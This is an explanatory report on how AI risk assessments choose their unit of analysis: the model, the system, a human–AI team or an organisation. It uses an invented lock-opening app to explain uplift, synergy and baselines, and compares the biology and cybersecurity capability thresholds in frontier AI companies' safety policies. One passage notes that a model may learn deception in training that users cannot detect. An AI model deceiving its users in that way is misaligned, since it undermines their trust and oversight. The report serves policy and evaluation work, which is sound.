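# Model, system or human–AI team: choosing the unit of analysis in AI risk assessment

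## What a unit of analysis is: model, system and human–AI team

In AI risk assessment, the unit of analysis is the thing whose capability or risk an assessor measures. It can be a trained AI model, the model together with the software that runs it, a person working with both, or a whole organisation. Companies and governments rely on these assessments to decide whether to release an AI product, how closely to guard it and who can use it. Much of the work is finding out whether the AI can help someone cause serious harm.

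The wording leaves the unit of analysis open. "This AI" may mean a file of numbers or a finished product, and "help someone" brings in a person whose own skill affects the result. As a mild stand-in for the dangerous cases, suppose a company makes an AI that advises people on opening locks. Locksmiths, people who have lost their keys and burglars all want it. The question is then whether the AI helps someone get through a door that isn't theirs.

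### The units

The model is the trained network, made up of its weights (the numbers set during training) and its architecture (how they fit together). The lock model takes in a photograph and some text and produces text. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a working loop. In the lock example, it lets the model search makers' catalogues, ask for a second photograph, keep notes and try again after a bad guess. A system is the model as it actually runs, with its scaffold, settings and safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as a check that the user lives at the address). One model can be part of several systems. For example, the AI company Anthropic built two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a single model.

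A human–AI team is one or more people doing a task with a system, such as the person on the doorstep with the app open, and an assessor judges it by the joint result. An organisation is a larger unit, such as a locksmith's firm with thirty staff, a van schedule and a stockroom. The app might double the number of jobs the firm finishes in a week by sorting the calls and ordering the parts, without making any locksmith better at locks, and a study of individual locksmiths would miss the change. The choice of unit can also change the verdict in real assessments. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that in November 2026 Anthropic judged that its overall pace of progress and the models it expected met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, but that its newest released model did not.

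| Unit | What the question becomes | How a tester might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the weights hold the skill to match a lock to the right tool? | Build the best scaffold available and see how far the model gets |
| System | Does the app, as it runs, pick the right tool? | Give it photographs and no further human help |
| Human–AI team | Does a person with the app open more doors than with a catalogue? | Compare people who have the app with people who do not |
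| Organisation | Does the firm finish more jobs? | Compare its output with and without the app |

The model, in the top row, can't be observed on its own. A tester has to run it with at least a prompt, some settings and a way of scoring the output. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tools that look for software flaws, concludes that capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together. In practice, a claim about "the model" is usually a claim about the best system that someone could build around it. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the top cybersecurity level in its safety policy. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step.

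"System" has a wider meaning in safety engineering than in the AI literature, which can confuse people who read both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists system safety analysis among its methods, which looks for hazards in the interactions between components, human factors and surroundings. An engineer using this method would count the person using the AI as part of the system.

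### Measured unit, threshold unit and duty-holder

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a duty, such as strengthening safeguards, when an AI reaches it. Readers have to work out which unit the threshold applies to, which unit the assessor tested, and who must act on the result. The answers can differ within a single rule.

Suppose a lock company adopts a rule that it will check every user's address if its app lets an untrained person open twice as many doors as a printed catalogue would. The threshold unit is a human–AI team, the untrained person with the app. To save money, the company tests the app by itself on a hundred photographs, so the measured unit is a system. The company is also the duty-holder, the party that the rule requires to assess the risk or act on it. A good score on the photographs is some evidence about how well untrained people could open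 real doors with the app, but somebody still has to justify that inference.

The same split appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Although this threshold is worded as a property of the model, it depends on what a novice can do with the model, so facts about the weights alone could not satisfy it. In its routine automated tests, OpenAI runs a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and best scaffolds available, and treats the scores as proxies for the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and makes a recommendation to the company's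 leadership, which makes the decision.

So the rule is about a team, the routine evidence comes from a system, and the duty rests on a company. That isn't necessarily a flaw. Automated tests are fast enough to run on every covered model, and the advisory group can ask for slower studies, including expert testing and laboratory work, when the scores leave doubt. But the decision depends on a judgement that links the units, and a reader should look for it. (These details come from the version of April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

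The party with the duty to assess need not be the model's maker. If the lock company licenses its model from a supplier and writes the scaffold itself, it knows things about the finished app that the supplier cannot know. Riegler and colleagues would place the duty on whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. They find that a party that only assembles a scaffold does not fit clearly into any of the roles in European AI law (provider, deployer, distributor and importer). Under their scheme, the supplier should still publish its own test results and disclose how it obtained them. They accept that a criminal who builds a scaffold will ignore any such duty, and they aim it at the people who produce capability figures or rely on them.

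### Uplift and synergy

P(h, m, s) is the success rate of person h with model m and scaffold s on a given task. A dash means that the person, model or scaffold is absent. P(–, m, s) is the rate in an autonomous run, in which the system does the task without human help after the initial instruction, and P(h, –, –) is the rate of a person with no AI. P₀(h) is the person's baseline rate, with whatever other tools the assessor has chosen for comparison.

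In an invented example, the task is to choose the right tool for each of 100 locks from a photograph. An untrained person with a printed catalogue gets 30 right, the app alone gets 60, and the person with the app gets 55.

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the baseline tools:

Uplift = P(h, m, s) − P₀(h) = 55% − 30% = 25 percentage points

As a ratio, the uplift is 55 ÷ 30, or about 1.8. The ratio and the difference can leave very different impressions when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold uplift but only 3 percentage points, so a threshold of "significant uplift" that doesn't specify which form to use leaves much to the assessor's judgment.

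The baseline matters at least as much. OpenAI's biology threshold compares novices with people who have the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The gains AI made between 2021 and 2023 therefore count as uplift only against OpenAI's baseline. Many thresholds do not state whether the comparison group has AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The same paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift", which it says presumes an improvement. The formula can still give a negative uplift, for example if the app confuses people.

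Synergy is the team's rate minus the better of the two rates alone:

Synergy = P(h, m, s) − max[P(h, –, –), P(–, m, s)] = 55% − 60% = −5 percentage points

The person did much better with the app than alone, but together they did slightly worse than the app alone. This could happen if the person corrected the app on 5 locks but overruled it on 10 where it was right. Suppose the app is wrong on 10 of the 30 locks that the person can match unaided. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would then score 70, for a synergy of +10. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) requires the joint accuracy to exceed both the AI's and the human's.

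*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human–AI teams beat people working alone but did worse than the better of the person and the AI, meaning that synergy was negative. Those experiments predate current models, and the average may also partly reflect how they were designed. A reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. It also found tentative evidence that synergy was higher when people were told how their answers had turned out. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points over solo baselines, almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right. Whether synergy is positive or negative seems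 to depend on the task and on how well people judge the AI, so an assessor can't assume it will be positive.

In an assessment of harm, the sign of the synergy shows which test gives the higher number. When synergy is negative, an autonomous run shows more ability than a study of assisted people, as has often happened with novices in biology. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that tests for dangerous capabilities are essentially tests of a human–AI team and that focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. That is right for tasks with a step the system cannot do, but not for the photograph task. If the task were to open the door rather than choose a tool, the app alone would score zero because it cannot act physically. If the untrained person opens 5 doors in 100 alone and 20 with the app (invented numbers again), synergy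 is +15 points, and a test of the app alone would miss that gain.

### Capability and risk

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, scaffolding or further training. The lock model might match 35 locks in a plain chat window and 60 with the catalogue search, and someone might later write a scaffold that gets it to 75. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

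A capability test may switch off a model's safeguards, because a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. The threshold is used to decide whether the model needs safeguards, so testing with them on would be circular. The model could score low because of its safeguards, and the company could then use that score to justify removing them. Safeguards can also fail, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the address check. How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on who will get access to what. If a company plans to release the weights, testers following OpenAI's framework would also try training the model further, because outsiders will be able to do so.

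Risk differs from capability because it depends not only on what the model can do, but also on who can access it, how many of them intend harm, what stops them and how bad the outcome would be. A test of risk therefore has to take safeguards into account. OpenAI does this in a separate safeguards report, which covers how well the protections work and what risk of severe harm remains. Anthropic commits to publishing, for each kind of threat, the risk that remains after its mitigations.

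If the address check turns away nine in ten burglars, who go back to the printed catalogue, the invented figures give burglars an overall success rate in choosing a tool of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 55%, or 32.5%. The uplift that reaches burglars falls from 25 percentage points to 2.5, or from 250 extra successes per thousand attempts to 25. If the number of burglars then doubles, so does the number of extra successes. The model's capability stays the same in both cases.

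Some companies set their risk tolerance by marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. If a rival's lock app is just as good and doesn't check addresses, this one's marginal risk is close to zero even with its address check switched off.

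## Choosing a unit from the decision at hand

Suppose the lock company has trained a better model. It could publish the weights, sell access through an API (which lets other firms' software use the model while it stays on the company's computers), or license the model only to qualified locksmiths. Meanwhile, a chain of hardware shops is deciding whether to buy the finished app for its counter staff. A score on a hundred photographs is of some use in all four decisions, but each also needs a different additional test.

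### Five questions to ask before testing

The assessor should first ask what decision the result will inform, because that determines how much about the model and its use is still undecided. Before a training run there is no finished model, so the evidence has to come from earlier models or from the amount of computing power the developer plans to use. A decision to publish weights covers every scaffold anyone might later build around them. Opening an API covers systems the company can still monitor and change, a licence covers particular users, and a purchase covers one product in one workplace.

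The choice of unit also depends on who or what would cause the harm. The lock company might worry about burglars, careless locksmiths, or an app that orders tools nobody asked for. It might also worry that an employee will sell the model's weights, and testing the model won't show how likely that is.

An autonomous run is enough if the system can do the whole task, but not if a person has to do part of it, such as picking a lock. An assessor should go through the task one step at a time, because whether a step needs a person can change whenever the scaffold gains a tool. For example, a person may have to copy the system's commands into another program in January, but by June the scaffold may run them itself.

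The assessor should then ask who can still change the outcome. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's access to information, ability to respond, and actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. The same criteria can help in choosing a unit of analysis. The lock company can close an account or remove a tool, while the hardware chain can train its staff but can't change the model. The chain can use a finding about the weights to decide whether to buy, but for very little else.

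Finally, the choice of unit depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, argue that preventing harm in advance is worth more when the harm is hard to undo or arrives too fast for a response. The drawback is that somebody has to predict the harm and may restrict too much. An irreversible decision therefore needs a unit that covers as much of the future as possible, while a reversible one can rest on a narrower test followed by monitoring. However, closing an API only stops further use and doesn't undo the burglaries that have already happened.

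### The case for testing models

Before release, the developer controls the model and can train it differently, delay it or withhold it. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them. Testing the model also saves work, because one result can apply to thousands of products. This works best when the test finds that the model can't do something. If the lock model can't match locks even with the best scaffold and a determined tester, most apps built on it won't be able to either, although a provider's tests only set a lower bound on what the model can do.

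Some harms also look the same in every setting. Curl and Rozenshtein give the production of child sexual abuse material as an example, and say measures early in the supply chain suit such harms. They add that these harms are rare, since most AI abilities have both good and bad uses.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, in places such as email scanners. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious page. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model never sees the linked page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The paper makes a similar point about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.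 The paper cites research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, including abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest.

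The phishing argument is strong against the idea that a model can be safe by itself, but much weaker against measuring what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as an early warning of new abilities such as automating a whole cyberattack. They want outside parties to lead it, because a developer that builds a powerful attack tool may discover a misuse it can't prevent, which gives it a reason not to look. In this report's terms, they would test the strongest system an attacker could assemble instead of testing whether the model alone refuses.

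Some of their evidence is dated. They reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the company's top cybersecurity level is reason enough to measure the added risk again. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), still prefer making society more resilient to restricting what companies release, but also discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. That reluctance strengthens the case for testing models, because if nobody has built downstream defences, the release decision may be the last point at which anyone can act.

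### The case for testing systems

Tools and permissions determine much of what a model can do, as with the lock model's catalogue search, but computing power at the time of use also matters. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1 did better the longer it could think, and that o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing power to train.

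This makes training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, a less reliable stand-in for danger. Caputo (2025) explains that it appealed to regulators because they could track the resources that went into a large training run, use them to roughly predict the model's abilities, and concentrate on the big companies that could best bear the burden. The link between compute and abilities has weakened as progress has come to depend on other methods. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI without a fixed compute threshold, and says its boundary moves with tools, permissions and operating environments as well as with the technology.

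An older argument for assessing systems comes from safety engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrowed the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means a description of the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. Khlaaf argued that, without such limits, general models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risk. For the lock app, the description might cover household locks, daylight photographs and verified addresses. An assessor could then look for hazards inside those limits and for ways the app might operate outside them.

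Systems can change quickly. The company may add a tool and double the time limit within days, and attackers choose their own operating conditions. A result for last month's system could therefore be wrong about this month's, even if the weights haven't changed. The remedy is to state exactly which system the assessor tested and to agree in advance which changes require another test. A new permission to make purchases should require one, but a new button colour shouldn't. The relevant system for misuse is the best one a likely attacker could assemble, while for a product it is the one on sale. There is a good argument that whoever builds the product's scaffold should assess that system.

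### The case for testing people with AI

Most accounts of misuse involve a person, and that person may be what limits the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor say the hard parts for a would-be bioterrorist are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result, rather than finding information. They criticise an early OpenAI study of biological threats for measuring only a few hours of information-gathering, which left open whether AI helps people with the other steps. A test of the system alone would also leave that question open.

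An assessment may also need to include people when nobody intends harm. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues) proposes evaluations for harms that develop over repeated use. A test that scores one answer to one question can't detect a harm that takes weeks to appear.

But studies of people are slow, and a model may be out of date before the study ends. The participants also differ from the people the assessor is worried about. A volunteer who knows the exercise is harmless may give up sooner than a determined criminal. As systems take over more steps, a study that requires a person could also understate what the system does unaided. Such studies therefore can't be the only test for every new model, but they can still serve as a periodic check on faster tests. If people with the app get stuck at the same physical step every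 time, a higher score on photographs should change the assessment less than it otherwise would.

The Knight Institute essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (Mulligan, Marda and Wang, 2026) would widen the unit further, to the use case, meaning a particular use of AI in its setting. American federal agencies already have instructions to assess AI by use case. The essay takes the sociotechnical view that people, organisations and technology produce harm together, so an assessor should begin with a harm and work back to the parts that contribute to it. It compares testing models to repairing the levees in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The repairs cost $14.5 billion, but weak public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The comparison shows that a disaster can have several causes, but not that inspecting levees is a poor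 use of money.

Mulligan and colleagues are more persuasive when they discuss sexual images made or shared without consent. Here each party can act on the part it controls. Dataset builders can remove real images before training, model developers can test whether their models produce fake ones, payment firms can cut off sites that sell them, and search engines can delist them. Testing the model's output is clearly useful in this case because the output is itself the harm. Mulligan and colleagues accept that model evaluations are necessary but object to treating them as sufficient.

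The main difficulty with assessing use cases is that an assessor can't list every use of a general model before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules based on use can become very broad. Texas bill HB 1709, considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and services. On their reading, it could have applied to a business that merely advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert. They also note that users can't be expected to detect deception that a model learned in training. Mulligan and colleagues would limit the burden by having deployers (the organisations that put an AI system to use) assess only their own use cases, with help from outside experts and shared testing facilities. That is reasonable for the hardware chain, but it gives the lock company little help in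 deciding whether to publish its weights.

For a buyer or operator, the wider unit can change what counts as an improvement. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, consider a plant that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The standard risk equation lists accident scenarios, their likelihoods and their consequences:

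R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Here sᵢ is a scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its possible harm. If the plant adds one component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data, the calculated risk typically falls. The equation has no separate term for whether operators are trained to use these components, or whether managers put speed before safety. Flehmig and colleagues therefore add a factor for "socio-technical alignment", meaning how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together. It runs from just above 0 to 2, with values below 1 reducing the risk and values above 1 increasing it. Their case study is qualitative, so the scale is only a proposal, but a buyer could still use technology, operators and organisation as a checklist before paying for another monitor.

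### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the target of regulation. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

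Rules that apply to particular models have weaknesses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, after an amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. It is hard to decide which calculations to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and regulators would need a rule for each case. A trigger based on dangerous abilities avoids the counting but creates a worse problem, since a company could escape the rules by not looking for those abilities.

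Some risks also can't be attributed to any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, miss a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might own a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has already shipped doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later.

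A company could try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Another objection is that small companies may come to build dangerous models too. If such abilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan say, rules for the largest developers will still be necessary but may not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

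This is mainly a proposal about which companies should have duties, so it leaves open what they should measure. A spending threshold determines whether the rules apply to a company but doesn't measure what its models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies might report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models or systems. Somebody would still have to test the models and systems. Under the proposal, though, a company could no longer avoid its duties by arguing that a modified model isn't a new one.

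### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A threshold can limit either what an AI can do or how much harm people will tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, the increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage.

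Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they limit risk itself, which is what people care about. Setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also help the company spend its safety budget consistently, and it avoids committing the company to particular safety measures too early. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider governments the most legitimate bodies to do so.

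Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risks, so the paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Training compute would serve only as an early filter to identify models that deserve closer attention. If risk estimates improve, companies could rely more on risk thresholds.

A risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI's abilities to actual harm, has to connect the unit that was measured to the unit the threshold applies to. Suppose the lock company will accept at most 50 extra burglaries a year and expects burglars to use its app in 1,000 attempts. It can then tolerate an uplift of at most 5 percentage points in the share of doors opened. To turn that into a limit on the photograph score, the company has to know how the score relates to what people achieve with the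 app, and the best way to find out is to study people using it. The company can then use the cheaper photograph test for later versions until the app or its users change enough to make the old relationship doubtful.

If a company gives only a capability threshold, a reader should ask what harm it had in mind and how it derived the threshold from that harm. If the company doesn't explain this, the threshold may still be a sensible precaution, but passing the test is little evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

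### Matching the unit to the decision

The second unit in each row is there to catch a likely mistake in assessing the first. Some decisions need more than two units. For instance, a company that opens an API to a model that might help with a dangerous physical task may also need a study of people using the model.

| Decision | Primary unit | Second unit, as a check | What the check could reveal |
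|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Model: the closest earlier version, with a strong scaffold | Organisation | Poor security or risky internal uses |
| Publish the weights | Model: with the best scaffold and further training | Human–AI team | Whether practical work still limits users |
| Open an API | System: as customers will use it, with safeguards on | Model: with safeguards off | What users could do if the safeguards failed |
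| License a user | Human–AI team: that kind of user with the system | Organisation | Whether the licensee can keep other people out |
| Buy a product | Human–AI team: the buyer's staff doing their own work | System | Whether mistakes come from the product or from how staff use it |
| Use AI to speed up a company's own research | Organisation | System: in autonomous runs | New abilities that have not yet affected the company's output |
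| Choose which developers a law covers | Organisation | Model | Dangerous models from companies below the spending limit |

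## Which unit the AI companies' capability thresholds use

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies that contain capability thresholds. A reader can find the unit a threshold uses by marking in its wording the actor, the AI component, the baseline, the outcome, and how much of the work a person does. In the lock company's rule about checking addresses, the actor is the untrained person, the AI component is the app, the baseline is the printed catalogue, and the outcome is twice as many open doors. The person does all the physical work, so the unit is a human–AI team.

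If a person only sets the goal and the AI does the rest, the unit is a system. The word "model" doesn't reliably identify the unit, because companies use it in thresholds for both systems and human–AI teams. Gaps in the wording, such as a missing baseline, are also worth noting. Without a stated baseline, assessors have to choose their own, and two who choose differently could reach opposite verdicts.

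Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying the framework in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and reuses several of the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds.

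Google DeepMind's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version in September 2025, and DeepMind updated the announcement in April 2026. The third version covers more kinds of risk and revises the assessment process. The announcement describes the framework's subject as severe risks from advanced AI models, but this description doesn't establish which unit the capability thresholds use.

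### Biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, for non-novel weapons, covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. People do the work with the AI's help, so the unit is a human–AI team. Anthropic does not state a baseline or quantify "significantly".

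The higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it would enable such a team to design and deploy a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred.

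The unit is still a human–AI team, but what matters now is whether the model can take a particular person's place, not how much better the team does. If T is the team and e is the specialist, one way to write the condition is:

P(T, m, s) ≥ P₂₀₂₃(T + e), where P₂₀₂₃(T) is close to zero

Here P₂₀₂₃ is the success rate with the best AI models of 2023. A full experiment would compare the team's success with 2023 tools, with the new model, and with the specialist. Nobody should run that experiment with a real weapon, so assessors have to use safer, partial tasks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of one such judgement, reports that Anthropic ran automated tests and tests involving people before concluding that the model fell short of the threshold. It also describes the assessment as covering whether a model can speed up expert researchers, which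 is broader than whether it can replace one.

The broader reading matters because Anthropic changed this threshold in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the change was meant to follow the threat more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new wording covers substitution for scarce expertise but not other ways a model could help. The objection seems right on a strict reading. A specialist already on the team who gets ten times as much done with the model would not count, because the model hasn't replaced anybody.

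Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having the capabilities in the lower of the two thresholds, but judged that it did not cross the higher one. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed since the policy began. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the next capability level. In version 3.4, the thresholds are part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards beside these recommendations and does not promise to meet all of them alone.

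OpenAI's lower biology threshold, High, concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, and its unit is also a human–AI team. Unlike Anthropic's lower threshold, it doesn't cover deploying the weapon, although OpenAI's tests include questions about every stage up to release.

The Governance Framework lists the same threshold as Tier 2 and gives examples of what would meet it. OpenAI mentions accurate and detailed information, similar to what an expert would give in person, that helps a user solve problems. Most of this describes the model's answers, which a tester can grade without recruiting novices. But a novice may not be able to act on a good answer. OpenAI partly allows for this by accepting that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

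The unit changes at OpenAI's higher level, Critical. A model can qualify by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which makes the unit a human–AI team. It can also qualify if it could complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. In that case the unit is a system, and the threat can be either novel or already regulated.

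High and Critical are therefore on different scales. A system might operate laboratory equipment well enough to reach Critical while most novices still struggled to follow its advice. So even a careful study that found almost no uplift for novices could be weak evidence that the model was below Critical.

### How many novices must succeed

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the High biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify what share of novices must be helped either.

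The missing number affects what a study can show. Suppose 100 novices attempt a safe stand-in for the task and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This result is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold if the threshold means most novices, but almost no evidence if it means 0.01% of them. Ruling out a 0.01% success rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 participants without a success.

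OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That includes people of very different ability. The few who succeed will probably be the most capable or persistent, so an average across all novices could hide their success.

A company could choose the share by working back from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose it expects 20 determined novices to make an attempt over ten years, and will accept at most a one-in-ten chance that the model adds a success. It can then tolerate an uplift of about half a percentage point, since 20 × 0.5% = 10%. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the number of attempts would be very uncertain. But even a rough figure would let an outsider see whether "novices" means one in ten or one in ten thousand.

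### What happens to a fixed baseline over time

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 and Anthropic's with 2023 both stay fixed while the available tools improve. If P_now(h) is what a person can do with the tools available today, then:

P(h, m, s) − P₂₀₂₁(h) = [P(h, m, s) − P_now(h)] + [P_now(h) − P₂₀₂₁(h)]

The first bracket is what the new model adds to today's tools, and the second is how much those tools have improved since 2021. In the lock example, suppose untrained people could match 30% of locks in 2021, can match 50% with apps already on sale, and match 55% with the new app. The uplift is 25 percentage points against 2021 but 5 against today's apps. A new app no better than its rivals would still show an uplift of 20 points against 2021. Eventually almost every competent model crosses the threshold, which then no longer distinguishes a dangerous advance from an ordinary release.

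A baseline that moved every year could be worse. If five releases each added 5 points to the one before, none would reach a threshold of 10 points, even though the total gain would be 25 points. Against a fixed baseline, the second release would reach the threshold. A fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all, while comparison with today's tools is more useful for estimating how much one more release would add.

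OpenAI partly separates these questions. It includes the 2021 tools in the capability threshold, while its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging safeguards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds relatively little to the total.

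Measuring against an old baseline also gets harder each year. A tester can block a control group from using AI, but can't give its members the education and habits of 2021, or a web without the AI-written text added since then. Using results from an old control group avoids that problem, but those people may differ from today's participants in other ways.

Anthropic's wording also leaves the comparison date unclear. Its novel-weapons threshold refers to the expertise that is "currently the primary barrier", while a footnote suggests 2023 as the comparison year. If earlier models supply that expertise, it may stop being the primary barrier. Comparing with 2023 is more sensible, because otherwise a model could make the threshold obsolete by reaching it. But the year is only an example, so Anthropic could choose another without changing the text.

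### Cybersecurity thresholds

OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. The wording doesn't specify an actor or a baseline year. A person might still choose the targets and approve the main steps, so the unit could be a system or a human–AI team.

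In Tier 2 of the Governance Framework, OpenAI narrows the description by adding that the model must give substantial uplift to "small organizations", which makes the unit a human–AI team. The rest of the description is almost the same.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the concern that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work. The word "including" in the High threshold leaves some room to count a model that did this. But Tier 1, the lowest level in the Governance Framework, covers material technical assistance to active operations using known methods. A model that made a skilled attacker five times faster, without automating anything from start to finish, could plausibly stay in Tier 1, which is a weakness if the harm depends on how much attackers get done.

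A model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways. A "tool-augmented model" qualifies if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. Both criteria describe a system running autonomously.

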